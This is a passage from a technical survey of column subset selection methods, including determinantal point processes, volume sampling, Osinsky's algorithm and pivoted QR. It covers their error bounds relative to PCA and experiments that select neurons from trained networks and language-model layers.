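The proof requires only that the columns of Vₖ are orthonormal, so sampling with any other orthonormal basis V of k directions gives an expected error of at most k + 1 times ‖X − XVVᵀ‖². For k = 50, using an approximate decomposition with 10% more squared error than PCA therefore raises the factor from 51 to 56.1. The guarantee is much weaker when the directions come from a single random projection of the data, the method that requires the least computation. Cortinovis and Kressner prove a factor of (k + 1)(k + 3) for this method with k + 2 selected columns, which is 2,703 for k = 50.

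A single draw can also have a much larger error than the average. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its mean with probability at most 1%, so the error is at most 100(k + 1) times PCA's with probability at least 99%. For k = 50, that is 5,100 times. Drawing several subsets and keeping the best gives a much stronger guarantee. Each draw has at least an even chance of an error no greater than 2(k + 1) times PCA's, or 102 times for k = 50. If a researcher draws ten subsets independently, computes E(S) for each and keeps the one with the smallest error, the chance that its error exceeds 102 times PCA's is below 0.1%.

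### When the bound is empty

Dividing both sides of the bound by the sum of squared entries of X gives a bound on the unexplained fraction. On average, the selected neurons leave at most k + 1 times the fraction that PCA leaves unexplained. No selection can leave more than 100% unexplained, so the bound is informative only if PCA's unexplained fraction is below 1/(k + 1). For k = 50, this means PCA must explain over 98% of the sum of squares.

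| Number of neurons k | PCA must explain more than this for the bound to be informative | PCA must explain this much for an expected unexplained fraction of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 98.04% | 99.80% |
| 200 | 99.50% | 99.95% |

The fossil teeth pass this test easily. Two components left 4.5% of the variation unexplained, so two of the nine original measurements drawn by the DPP leave at most 13.5% unexplained on average. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, where one component explained 93%, the bound for a single coordinate is 14%, though almost all of the variation there may come from a few huge activations. At the embedding, where one component explained 5%, the bound is 190%.

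Choosing a larger k does not necessarily help, because the factor grows while PCA's error shrinks. Suppose again that the squared singular values of 4,096 neurons fall as 1/i². With k = 50, PCA leaves 1.2% unexplained, but the bound for the selected neurons is 61%. The bound is about the same for k = 10 and k = 100. It improves steadily with k only when the squared singular values fall faster than 1/i².

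### Bounds that use the whole spectrum

For volume sampling, the factor k + 1 can greatly overstate the error relative to PCA. With the 1/i² spectrum and k = 50, the exact formula (k + 1)eₖ₊₁/eₖ gives an expected error of about 2.4 times PCA's. Volume sampling therefore leaves 2.9% unexplained on average, compared with the 61% allowed by the factor of 51.

*Improved guarantees and a multiple-descent curve for Column Subset Selection* (Dereziński, Khanna and Mahoney, 2020) turns this observation into general bounds for volume sampling. If the squared singular values fall roughly as i⁻ᵃ with a > 1, the factor is at most a constant times a, however large k is. If they fall exponentially, with each about 1 − δ times the one before, the factor is at most a constant times 1 + δk, which improves on k + 1 when δ is small. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it can't be used to calculate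 a bound for a particular layer.

Both results come from a more general theorem based on the stable rank of the spectrum beyond position s,

(σₛ₊₁² + σₛ₊₂² + … + σᵣ²)/σₛ₊₁².

This is the number of singular values as large as σₛ₊₁ that it would take to make up the remaining sum of squares. Let t be s plus this stable rank. For k between s and t, the factor is roughly

(1 + s/(k − s)) √(1 + 2(k − s)/(t − k)).

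The first part falls as k increases above s, and the square root rises as k approaches t. If the spectrum has a long flat stretch after position s, both parts are close to 1 for a range of k between s and t. The exact statement has an extra factor of up to 4 and applies only when k exceeds s by at least 54, so it does not cover k = 50. Dereziński and colleagues regard these restrictions as artifacts of their proof.

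Real spectra may have several flat stretches separated by drops, and the error ratio can then rise and fall repeatedly as k grows, which Dereziński and colleagues call a multiple-descent curve. For example, suppose the first 20 squared singular values are equal, and the rest are equal to each other but far smaller. By the exact formula, volume sampling has nearly the same error as PCA for k below 20. The ratio jumps to 21 at k = 20, then falls to 11 at k = 21 and 3 at k = 29. The ratio is therefore worst at the drop, where a person looking at a plot of the singular values would be most inclined to stop. The error is nevertheless much smaller at k = 20 than at k = 19, because PCA's error has become tiny. Dereziński and colleagues also construct matrices for which every subset has a ratio close to the worst case at several values of k, so no selection method could avoid the peaks.

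These results do not carry over to the projection DPP. The expected error of volume sampling depends only on the singular values, but that of the DPP also depends on Vₖ, which describes how the principal directions spread their weights over the neurons. For the 1/i² spectrum, the best bound above for the DPP that uses only the singular values is still 61%.

### Choosing more than k columns

The ratio in the example with 20 large singular values falls quickly once k passes the drop, and this suggests choosing a few more neurons than PCA has components. Guruswami and Sinop prove that it works for every matrix. If volume sampling picks r ≥ k columns, the expected error is at most

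(r + 1)/(r + 1 − k)

times E_PCA(k). To prove it, they show that eᵣ₊₁/eᵣ can only grow when one makes the singular values more equal. They replace the first k squared singular values by their average, do the same for the rest, and evaluate the ratio for this flattened spectrum. For r = k the result is the old factor k + 1.

| Neurons picked | Factor relative to PCA with 50 components | PCA must explain more than this for the bound to be informative |
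|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 98.04% |
| 51 | 26 | 96.2% |
| 60 | 5.5 | 82.0% |
| 99 | 2 | 50% |
| 549 | 1.1 | 9.1% |

One extra neuron roughly halves the factor, and 49 extra neurons reduce it to 2. If PCA with 50 components explains 90% of the sum of squares, the bound guarantees nothing for 50 neurons, but 99 neurons drawn by volume sampling leave at most 20% unexplained on average. In general, k/ε + k − 1 columns are enough for a factor of 1 + ε. Guruswami and Sinop give a matrix for which no choice of k/ε columns does noticeably better than that factor, so the guarantee can't be improved much.

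Independent draws have no comparable guarantee. Belhadji and colleagues quote a result from Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan that sampling by leverage score brings the error within a factor of 1 + ε of PCA's, with probability 0.7, after 3200k²/ε² draws. For k = 50 and ε = 1, that is eight million draws from a layer of 4,096 neurons.

The bound of Guruswami and Sinop applies when the reconstruction can use every combination of the r chosen columns. *Near-Optimal Column-Based Matrix Reconstruction* (2011) shows that a number of columns proportional to k/ε is also enough to come within a factor of 1 + ε of PCA when the reconstruction can use only k combinations of them. Someone who wants a summary with only k coordinates, each a mixture of a few hundred neurons, would need this version.

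The bound for r columns is useful even if one does not want extra neurons, because the r columns can be compared with PCA at any k smaller than r. With the 1/i² spectrum and r = 50, comparing with 25 components shows that volume sampling leaves at most 4.6% unexplained on average. The exact figure is 2.9%.

The obvious way to pick r neurons with the projection DPP is to use r principal directions, but the bound is then r + 1 times E_PCA(r), which may not shrink as r grows. An alternative is to keep the original k directions and pick more than k neurons. *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* (Kozyrev and Osinsky, 2026) studies a form of volume sampling that can pick more rows of Vₖ than it has columns. Citing Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu, the paper notes that one can do this by drawing k neurons from the projection DPP and then adding r − k others uniformly at random. These extra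 neurons make the reconstruction more stable. The expected sum of squared entries of the pseudoinverse of V_S, which measures how strongly a residual can distort the coordinates, falls from k(d − k + 1) to k(d − k + 1)/(r − k + 1). With k = 50 and d = 4,096, adding 49 random neurons reduces it from 202,350 to 4,047.

### Adding neurons to an existing selection

A researcher who has already studied 50 neurons may later have time for ten more. A fresh draw of 60 would probably discard much of the earlier work. Grigori and Xue solve this with a conditional DPP, which samples a larger subset on the condition that it contains the old one. If K is the kernel for the larger number of directions and S is the set to keep, the new neurons come from a DPP with kernel

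K − K(:,S) K_S⁻¹ K(S,:),

where K(:,S) holds the columns of K for the neurons in S and K(S,:) holds the rows. This is the same projection step that the ordinary sampler performs after each pick, applied to all the old neurons at once. The old set need not come from a DPP. It could consist of neurons that someone has already interpreted, provided that their rows of V are linearly independent.

The guarantee gets weaker with each stage. If the first stage picks k neurons with the DPP and the second adds p more, the expected error is at most (k + 1)(p + 1) times PCA's error with k + p components. For 50 neurons and then ten, the factor is 51 × 11 = 561, compared with 61 for a single draw of 60. With more stages, the factors multiply, so picking 50 neurons one at a time gives 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. If another method picked the first k neurons, the second stage still multiplies the error by at most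 p + 1, but the starting error depends on how well those neurons fit the principal subspace.

Grigori and Xue also use the factor k + 1 to choose k. Their procedure adds directions until E_PCA(k) is below a tolerance divided by k + 1, then draws the neurons, which keeps the expected error within the tolerance. This works well when the spectrum drops quickly, but can select far more neurons than needed when it drops slowly. With the 1/i² spectrum and a tolerance of 10% of the sum of squares, it would select more than 3,400 of the 4,096 neurons. Volume sampling needs only 23 for the same guarantee, by Guruswami and Sinop's bound.

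### Linear regression on the chosen neurons

Even when the total error is low, it could be concentrated in one combination of neurons, and a label that depends on that combination would be harder to predict. The largest squared singular value of the table of errors measures this worst case, and for PCA it is σₖ₊₁². The guarantees for this measure are much weaker. Belhadji and colleagues prove a bound of 1 + k(p − k) times PCA's value for the projection DPP, and *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (Deshpande and Rademacher, 2010) proves a bound of (k + 1)(d − k) times PCA's value for volume sampling. With k = 50 and p = d = 4,096 neurons, both factors exceed 200,000.

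Belhadji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a regression that uses only the chosen neurons, which is a linear probe with k inputs. They assume that the labels are y = Xw* plus independent noise of variance v, where w* holds one true weight per neuron. The excess risk is the mean squared difference between the fitted predictions and Xw*. For a regression on all neurons it is vr/N, where r is the rank of X. For one on the first k principal components it is at most

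(σₖ₊₁²‖w*‖² + vk)/N,

and for one on k neurons drawn by the DPP its average is at most

((1 + k(p − k)) σₖ₊₁²‖w*‖² + vk)/N.

Regressing on k neurons instead of all of them reduces the part of the error due to noise from vr/N to vk/N, but the regression loses whatever part of Xw* the chosen neurons cannot express. With 5,000 labelled inputs, using 50 of 4,096 neurons reduces the noise part from 0.82v to 0.01v, which may justify a considerable loss. With a million labelled inputs, the noise part is only 0.004v even with all the neurons, so the reason for using 50 would have to be that a person can read the resulting probe.

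Using the factor k + 1 tightens this bound in many cases. The squared error in reproducing Xw* is at most ‖w*‖² times E(S), so one can replace (1 + k(p − k))σₖ₊₁² with (k + 1)E_PCA(k). For the 1/i² spectrum with k = 50 and p = 4,096, this reduces the multiple of σₖ₊₁² from 202,301 to about 2,600.

Even so, the bound depends on the size of the weights in w*, and a label may need large weights if the activations represent its subject only weakly. Suppose that the label follows a single principal direction m beyond the first k, and that Xw* has a mean square of 1. Then ‖w*‖² is N/σₘ², and the first term of the bound for principal components is σₖ₊₁²/σₘ². This is at least 1, so the bound guarantees no improvement over a probe that predicts zero for every input. The bound is therefore useful for labels that depend on high-variance directions, but not for a label that depends on one of the directions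 PCA discards.

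## Numerical tests on data matrices and the variation between draws

The average error is at most k + 1 times that of PCA, but the error on a particular matrix may be far smaller. Researchers have measured the error on synthetic matrices, gene measurements, word counts and images. None of these matrices contains network activations, so how well the results apply to activations depends on whether activation matrices have similar singular values and leverage scores.

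### Small matrices with known leverage scores

Belhadji and colleagues began with matrices small enough to compute the average error exactly. Each had N = 100 rows and d = 20 columns, from which they selected k = 3 or k = 5 columns. There are only 1,140 subsets of three columns and 15,504 of five, so they could weight the error of every subset by its probability and add up the results. They built the matrices to have chosen singular values and leverage scores, using 200 leverage-score profiles for each set of singular values. The number p of columns with a nonzero leverage score ranged from k + 1 to 20.

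In one spectrum, the first k singular values were 100 and the rest were 0.1. Volume sampling had an average error of about k + 1 times PCA's on all of these matrices, matching its exact formula. The DPP's average error relative to PCA's rose linearly with p and stayed close to the bound 1 + k(p − k)/(d − k). For k = 3, the bound is 1.2 at p = 4 and 4 at p = 20, where the DPP no longer has an advantage over volume sampling.

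The bound fits so well because it is almost an exact formula for the error here. If all the discarded singular values are equal and det(V_S) ≠ 0 for every set S of k of the p columns, the bound equals the average error of X_S B, the reconstruction used to prove the factor k + 1. When the singular values drop from 100 to 0.1, least-squares coefficients are only slightly better than those in B. With a smoother spectrum (100, 10, 1 and then 0.1 for k = 3), both methods had errors below their bounds. For volume sampling, the exact formula gives 3.7, compared with the bound of 4.

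In a third spectrum, all 20 singular values were 1, so the columns were perpendicular and equally long, and every subset had an error ratio of 1. But even PCA with three components approximates this matrix poorly, leaving 85% of the sum of squares unexplained.

Belhadji and colleagues also tested spectra with k = 3, p = 20 and β close to its maximum of 17. One discarded singular value was 0.1 and the others were 0.0001. Their bound allows an average error of 52 times PCA's for these spectra. The measured averages varied more than those for β = 1 but were otherwise similar, and the team took this similarity as a hint that a better bound existed. A bound proved later limits the average error to k + 1 times PCA's, which is 4 times here.

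### Gene and text data

The larger tests used two tables of gene activity and two of word counts, with k = 10. Belhadji and colleagues drew 50 subsets with each of three random methods: the projection DPP, volume sampling and the double phase algorithm. They also ran two deterministic rules. One selects the ten columns with the highest leverage scores. The other, pivoted QR, repeatedly adds the column that the columns already chosen reproduce worst.

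Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas proposed the double phase algorithm in 2009. It first draws c columns independently, with probabilities proportional to their leverage scores. It then reduces these to k columns using a rank-revealing QR factorization, which swaps columns until the chosen ones are far from linearly dependent.

Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both methods had the same distribution of errors. Belhadji and colleagues made three comparisons per dataset, so they treated p-values below 0.017 as significant.

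| Dataset | Rows × columns | Highest leverage score | p-value, DPP better than volume sampling | p-value, double phase better than DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (genes) | 62 × 2,000 | about 0.014 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Leukemia (genes) | 72 × 7,129 | about 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Basehock (text) | 1,993 × 4,862 | about 0.8 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Relathe (text) | 1,427 × 4,322 | about 0.6 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.15 |

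Of the random methods, the double phase algorithm had the lowest errors on three datasets, with the DPP a close second. On Relathe, the two did not differ significantly. Volume sampling came last on all four.

The differences are statistically clear but small. All five methods had error ratios between roughly 1.05 and 1.5 on Basehock and between 1.4 and 1.8 on Colon, while the proved factor for k = 10 is 11. Belhadji and colleagues report errors only relative to PCA, so the results do not show what fraction of the data ten columns leave unexplained.

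The double phase algorithm also benefited from hand tuning. Belhadji and colleagues chose the number of candidates, c, that gave the best performance, usually about 10k (100 candidates for k = 10). The algorithm's guarantee requires c = 1600c₀²k log(800c₀²k), where c₀ is an unknown constant. Even with c₀ = 1, that is about 144,000 draws from a table with a few thousand columns, so the guarantee does not cover the version that performed best.

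Both deterministic rules did well on Basehock and badly on Colon. The leverage-score rule's results depend on how concentrated the scores are. The scores always add up to 10, but on Basehock a few words have very high scores and nearly determine the principal subspace. Belhadji and colleagues cite a theorem that if the scores of the chosen columns add up to k − ε, with ε below 1, the error ratio is at most 1/(1 − ε)². On Colon, it would take more than 600 genes for the scores to add up to 9. The top ten genes score only slightly higher than the others, and the rule doesn't prevent them from duplicating one another.

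Concentrated scores also help the DPP, because they reduce the effective number of columns in its bound. Volume sampling does not benefit, since its average error depends only on the singular values. This is consistent with the much smaller p-values for the DPP against volume sampling on the text data.

Belhadji and colleagues also used the chosen columns to predict artificial labels, as a linear probe would. When the label was a mixture of the first 20 principal components, regression on the components themselves did best and volume sampling did worst. The two swapped places when the label lay entirely outside those components. An original column contains a little of many low-variance directions, so a set of columns can help predict a label that the leading components miss completely. But the benefit can be tiny. On Basehock, even 30 columns explained at most about 1.4% of such a label.

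### One draw and the best of several

An average can describe a single draw badly. Cortinovis and Kressner construct a matrix with 10,000 columns in which, for k = 1, one column has a leverage score of 4/10,003 and the others have 1/10,003 each. Keeping the high-scoring column gives an error about 2,500 times PCA's, while any other column does about as well as PCA. The DPP picks the bad column in 0.04% of draws, so its average error ratio is

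0.9996 × 1 + 0.0004 × 2,500 ≈ 2,

which is the proved factor k + 1. Yet no single draw has a ratio anywhere near 2. A rule that always takes the highest leverage score picks the bad column every time.

By Markov's inequality, the lowest error among ten independent draws exceeds 2(k + 1) times PCA's error with probability at most 1/1,024. More draws allow a limit closer to k + 1 times PCA's error. With 50 draws, the lowest error is at most 1.1(k + 1) times PCA's with probability above 99%, because (1/1.1)⁵⁰ is about 0.0085.

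This argument works only if one measures the error of every draw and keeps the smallest. Choosing among ten unmeasured draws is no safer than drawing once. Fortunately, measuring the error takes little computation. With G = XᵀX, Grigori and Xue write it as

E(S) = tr(G − G(:,S) G_S⁻¹ G(S,:)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For 50 of 4,096 neurons, this takes about ten million multiplications, roughly as many as drawing the subset. Drawing and measuring 50 subsets therefore takes about a billion operations, far fewer than forming XᵀX.

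Belhadji and colleagues also tested the best of 50 draws, repeating this 20 times for each method. All five methods had error ratios below about 1.25 on Basehock. The ranking of the random methods did not change, and the double phase algorithm and the DPP again did not differ significantly on Relathe (p = 0.053).

### Deterministic and greedy alternatives

At least one subset must do as well as the average, and an algorithm by Osinsky finds such a subset without any random draws. It keeps a table of errors, which starts as the part of X that PCA leaves over, together with the rows wⱼ that the DPP sampler uses. If rⱼ is column j of the error table, picking neuron j increases the squared error of the reconstruction X_S B by

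‖rⱼ‖² / ‖wⱼ‖².

The DPP picks neuron j with probability proportional to ‖wⱼ‖², so the denominator cancels in the average over j. Osinsky's algorithm instead picks the neuron with the smallest increase, which is at most that average, then updates both tables and repeats. On every run, the error after k picks is at most k + 1 times PCA's error.

Cortinovis and Kressner note that the algorithm takes more computation than the DPP because it updates the error table after every pick. With a million rows, this is a serious drawback. But they also derive a version for symmetric matrices that makes the same picks from XᵀX alone. When it picks 50 of 4,096 neurons, its largest step is multiplying XᵀX by Vₖ, which takes about 840 million multiplications, so the method is also practical for a language model's layer.

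Deshpande and Rademacher had already found a deterministic version of volume sampling in 2010, with the same factor k + 1. Cortinovis and Kressner consider it hard to implement accurately because it needs the coefficients of high-degree characteristic polynomials. Kozyrev and Osinsky nevertheless recommend it for selecting columns that are far from linearly dependent, and cite a more stable variant.

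Pivoted QR needs no singular vectors, but its worst-case factor grows exponentially with k. Randomly pivoted Cholesky replaces the greedy choice with a random one, in which a column's probability is proportional to the squared length of the part that the earlier picks cannot reproduce. *Make the most of what you have* proves that the expected error is at most 1 + ε times that of PCA with r components if the number of columns is at least

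r/ε + r log(1/(εη)),

where η is PCA's unexplained fraction. To come within a factor of 2 of PCA with 50 components when η is 1%, the theorem requires 281 columns, while volume sampling needs 99.

The thesis also compares randomly pivoted Cholesky with other methods on 20 datasets, selecting 1,000 data points from each. The matrices hold similarities between data points, and the reported error corresponds to the unexplained fraction. Randomly pivoted Cholesky had the lowest error of the four selection methods on every dataset, and its error was between 1.6 and 12 times the optimum. Results for two datasets show how much the choice of method can matter.

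| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | COMET_MC_SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 0.121 | 3.65 × 10⁻³ |
| Independent draws by ridge leverage score | 0.110 | 2.44 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Greedy | 0.167 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Randomly pivoted Cholesky | 0.106 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Optimum, without restriction to original columns | 0.058 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

On MNIST, uniform random choice was 14% worse than the best method, and the greedy method was worse than both. On COMET_MC_SAMPLE, uniform choice was worse by a factor of about 85 million. A random subset of neurons may therefore be a strong baseline if a layer's singular values fall slowly, and a very weak one if they fall quickly. The comparison leaves out DPPs because of the computation they require, but this reason applies to general DPPs, which are much harder to sample than a projection DPP with known Vₖ.

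Grigori and Xue provide the most recent comparison that includes the projection DPP. They ran each random method 50 times on two synthetic matrices, a table of gene activity and 5,000 MNIST images, where each column is an image. The DPP's error stayed close to PCA's in all four cases, while independent draws by leverage score had higher errors and usually varied more. On MNIST, Osinsky's algorithm had the lowest error for every k from 20 to 300. Pivoted QR was competitive up to about k = 60, but eventually became less accurate than every other method.

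They also selected points from two similarity matrices, each built from 2,000 points in the plane. The DPP and randomly pivoted Cholesky had nearly identical errors on one matrix, and the DPP was slightly better on the other. Osinsky's algorithm did best or close to best on both.

The conditional DPP, which adds columns to an existing selection, did much better than its guarantee. When it selected 300 MNIST images in 15 stages of 20, the error bound was 21¹⁵ (about 7 × 10¹⁹) times PCA's error. The measured error was slightly below that of a single draw of 300 images.

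These results favour Osinsky's algorithm over the DPP when the only goal is a low reconstruction error, because the algorithm has the same guarantee without the risk of an unlucky draw. The DPP is still useful for producing many different subsets with little computation, and for showing how often each column appears in them.

### Stable errors and unstable lists

As the example with groups of identical neurons showed, different lists can have the same error. Belhadji and colleagues report only errors, but the leverage scores show how much the lists overlap. Two independent draws both contain column i with probability ℓᵢ², so on average they share

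ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + … + ℓ_d²

columns. On Colon the scores add up to 10 and none is above about 0.014, so the sum is at most 0.14. Two people who each draw ten genes will usually have no gene in common, even though both will have an error ratio between about 1.4 and 1.8. On Basehock, by contrast, the word with a score of about 0.8 appears in four out of five draws.

Keeping the best of several draws does not make the list more stable, because the best draw in another batch will probably be different. Osinsky's algorithm and pivoted QR always return the same list for the same matrix. However, if two neurons are almost interchangeable, a slight change in the data can replace one with the other, and a single list does not show this.

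An activation matrix records only a sample of the inputs that a network could receive, so a new sample gives a different XᵀX and therefore a different Vₖ. Each leverage score changes by at most the sine of the largest angle between the old and new principal subspaces. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, that sine is at most roughly the size of the change in XᵀX divided by σₖ² − σₖ₊₁². If σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are nearly equal, even a little sampling noise can change the leverage scores a lot.

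For example, suppose that neurons A and B are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest of the layer. Their activations are normally distributed, with mean squares of 1.00 and 0.99, and the first k directions have room for only one of them. With 1,000 independent inputs, the sampling noise is larger than the difference between the mean squares, and B gets the higher leverage score in about 44% of samples. With a million inputs, A's score is about 0.99. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a million tokens contain less information than this calculation assumes.

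In this example, keeping B instead of A adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. More generally, noise in Vₖ weakens the error bound only to the extent that the noisy directions explain less of X. A researcher can check both kinds of stability by splitting the inputs into two halves, comparing the leverage scores computed on each, then selecting neurons using one half and measuring the error on the other.

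Choosing k just before a large drop in the singular values makes σₖ² − σₖ₊₁² large, so the leverage scores vary less from one sample of inputs to the next. But the error ratio can also be highest there, as in the example with 20 large singular values. If PCA's error is tiny after the drop, the high ratio may be acceptable in exchange for more reproducible leverage scores.

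## Experiments that select neurons inside trained networks

Researchers used DPPs to sample neurons from trained networks before anyone had proved an error guarantee for the projection DPP. In *Diversity Networks*, Mariet and Sra (2015) used a DPP to shrink networks to save memory. Most later work on neuron selection has a similar goal or measures redundancy within layers. These experiments use real activations, unlike the tests on genes, words and images. However, they rarely use a selection rule that the theorems cover, and they usually measure accuracy instead of reconstruction error.

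### DIVNET

Mariet and Sra's method, DIVNET, picks a diverse set of neurons in a layer, removes the others and adjusts the outgoing weights of the remaining neurons to compensate. They tested it on fully connected networks of sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. The MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and those for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had three hidden layers of 1,000 each.

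The DPP starts from a table of similarities between neurons,

Lᵢⱼ = exp(−β‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²),

where xᵢ is neuron i's column of activations and β is 10 divided by the number of training inputs. The exponent is therefore −10 times the mean squared difference between the two neurons. Neurons that differ by 0.1 on every input have a similarity of 0.90, and neurons that differ by 0.5 have a similarity of 0.08. After adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry, DIVNET picks a set S of k neurons with probability proportional to det(L_S), which is small if the set contains similar neurons. Among the first 50 neurons of one MNIST layer, three stayed close to 1 on all ten example digits. A DPP sample of 50 from the same layer showed no such repetition.

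Removing neurons without any compensation increased the error sharply, even when the DPP chose them. DIVNET therefore refits the outgoing weights by least squares. Let W hold these weights, with one row per neuron and one column per neuron in the next layer. The next layer originally receives XW. If only the neurons in S remain, the weights that best preserve this input are C⁺XW, and the next layer receives CC⁺XW. The same projection defines the approximation error E(S), so

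‖XW − CC⁺XW‖² ≤ ‖W‖₂² E(S),

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W. A low approximation error therefore keeps the next layer's input nearly unchanged, as long as the outgoing weights are not too large. If the projection DPP makes the selection, the bound that Cortinovis and Kressner proved for it limits the average squared change to (k + 1)‖W‖₂² times PCA's error.

The table gives DIVNET's average test errors over five networks per dataset, with no retraining after the refit.

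| Hidden neurons kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29% | 62% |
| 50% | 17% | 54% |
| 75% | 7% | 52% |
| 100% | 3% | 51% |

On MNIST, removing half the neurons raises the error almost sixfold. The increase on CIFAR-10 is much smaller, but the full network already misclassifies half the images.

Mariet and Sra also refitted networks after removing neurons at random, and the refit greatly improved these networks too. DIVNET still did better, especially in the last hidden layer, but much of its success comes from the refit rather than the DPP. When they removed neurons during training instead of afterwards, the DPP had no significant advantage over random choice, with or without the refit.

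Mariet and Sra report that the Gaussian kernel above gave much better results than a linear one, though they give no figures. A DPP with the linear kernel XᵀX and a fixed number of neurons is volume sampling, so the version that worked worse has the k + 1 guarantee. The projection DPP has the same guarantee, but this result does not show that it would also do worse, because it ignores the sizes of the leading singular values, while volume sampling favours neurons with large activations.

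The guarantees for linear reconstruction do not apply to the Gaussian kernel. Its entries are inner products of transformed activation columns, so DIVNET performs volume sampling on the transformed columns, and the factor k + 1 bounds the error in reconstructing those. The selected neurons can still reconstruct the original columns badly. A neuron whose activations are the sum of two others' may resemble neither of them, so DIVNET may select all three even though one is redundant. It can also select two neurons when one is always half as active as the other, which the projection DPP would never do.

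### Why a DPP helps when neurons are copies

Later theory explains DIVNET's advantage over random choice in an idealised setting. Acharyya, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Neural Network Pruning*, study a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" with M hidden neurons. The student has several times as many neurons, and after training they form M groups, each made up of copies of one teacher neuron. A DPP never picks two copies from the same group. If it picks k ≤ M neurons and the outgoing weights are refitted, the student's error is

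(M − k)v²/6,

where v is the teacher's outgoing weight, the same for every neuron. The error is zero when k = M.

Suppose that M = 50 and the student has 200 neurons in groups of four. A uniformly random choice of 50 misses any given group with probability

(150 × 149 × 148 × 147)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.31.

Even after the refit, random choice therefore leaves 31% of the error that would result from removing every neuron, and the DPP leaves none.

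Tran and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of different sizes and teachers with unequal weights. They prove that no other random rule with the same inclusion probability for each neuron has a lower expected error after the refit. The chance of covering a group is at most the sum of its neurons' inclusion probabilities, and it equals the sum only if the rule never selects two neurons from that group together. The DPP meets this condition for every group. But real layers rarely contain exact copies, and Tran and colleagues still call the theoretical understanding of DIVNET an open question.

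Acharyya and colleagues also prove that, for the same number of remaining weights, deleting individual weights at random gives a lower error than choosing neurons with a DPP without the refit. With four copies per group and k = M, the errors are 0.0935Mv² for random weight deletion and 0.0938Mv² for the DPP, and the refit would reduce the DPP's error to zero. Deleting weights is also of little use for producing a short list of neurons, since every neuron stays in the network.

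### Column subset selection on activations

Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, apply column subset selection directly to activation matrices. They choose neurons with pivoted QR and fold the removed ones into the next layer by least squares. They explain that PCA can't replace this selection because a principal component mixes activations after the nonlinearity, and in general no choice of incoming weights would make a single neuron produce that mixture. A chosen neuron already has incoming weights that produce its activations.

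For a network with one hidden layer, they bound the error on new inputs. If R₀ is the full network's mean squared error and R_change is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the full and reduced networks, the reduced network's error is at most

(√R₀ + √R_change)².

For example, R₀ = 0.04 and R_change = 0.01 give a limit of 0.09. Estimating R_change requires only unlabeled inputs. The theorem adds a term for the gap between the inputs used for selection and new ones, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Chee and colleagues believe this term is too pessimistic.

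They also measure whether a reduced network still makes the same decisions as the original. They reduced VGG16, an image classifier with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, to half its original computation. Removing channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) at random or by weight size, followed by extensive retraining, gave about the same accuracy as pivoted QR. The predictions, however, differed:

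| Network compared with the original | Same prediction |
|---|---|
| Reduced with pivoted QR and least squares | 97.3% |
| Reduced by weight size, then retrained | 93.2% |
| Reduced at random, then retrained | 93.2% |
| Full-size network trained independently | 93.0% |

The retrained networks agreed with the original barely more often than an unrelated network did. Accuracy after retraining is therefore very weak evidence about whether the remaining neurons still do what they did before. The randomly reduced network was retrained instead of refitted by least squares, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing neurons with pivoted QR. In DIVNET, refitting alone helped random selections considerably. *STAT* (2024) extends this kind of column selection to the neurons and attention heads of transformers.

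### Random subsets as the baseline

Random neurons can do well even without a refit when the task is to predict labels with a linear probe. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied the last hidden layer of 30 image networks. In one of these, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the layer has 2,048 neurons. A probe on a random 20% of them (about 410) classified CIFAR-10 images with an accuracy within 5% of that of a probe on all of them. Different random draws gave almost the same accuracy.

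The number of neurons needed depends on the task. To reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy, a probe on ResNet50 needed 10% of the layer's neurons for CIFAR-10 and for pet breeds, 50% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 80% for flower species. The number also depends on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, the probe needed about 90% of them.

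Dropping neurons also reduced accuracy much more for a few classes than for the others, so a subset with a small average loss can still lack most of the information about one class. A researcher looking for a rare property could easily miss it in such a subset.

Nanda and colleagues also compared probes on random neurons with probes on the same number of principal components. The probe on random neurons was less accurate until the sample reached about 20% of the layer, after which the two were nearly equal. PCA is therefore too weak a benchmark for a selection method at these larger sizes. If a probe on 500 neurons drawn by the DPP matches one on 500 principal components, 500 random neurons might have done just as well. The DPP has to beat uniform random draws of the same size from the same layer.

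It is most likely to do so with small subsets, which are also the ones a person could study. Someone can examine 20 neurons, but examining 410 is already a large project.

Probe accuracy is not a reliable measure of reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues also trained probes on random projections, in which each of the k coordinates is a random mixture of all the neurons. These probes did significantly worse than probes trained on randomly chosen neurons, even though random projections have a guarantee for linear reconstruction that uniformly random selection lacks. The experiment did not measure reconstruction error, but its result suggests that something else also affects accuracy, such as how easily the probe can learn from the coordinates. Neurons selected by a DPP might therefore reconstruct a layer better than randomly chosen ones without improving a probe.

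### Random neurons in language models

Language models show similar redundancy. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues found in 2020 that a small share of the neurons in two language models was enough for several tasks, according to Nanda and colleagues. Dalvi's team used a feature selection method to choose neurons from all the layers together, so the result does not show how well random neurons from one layer would perform.

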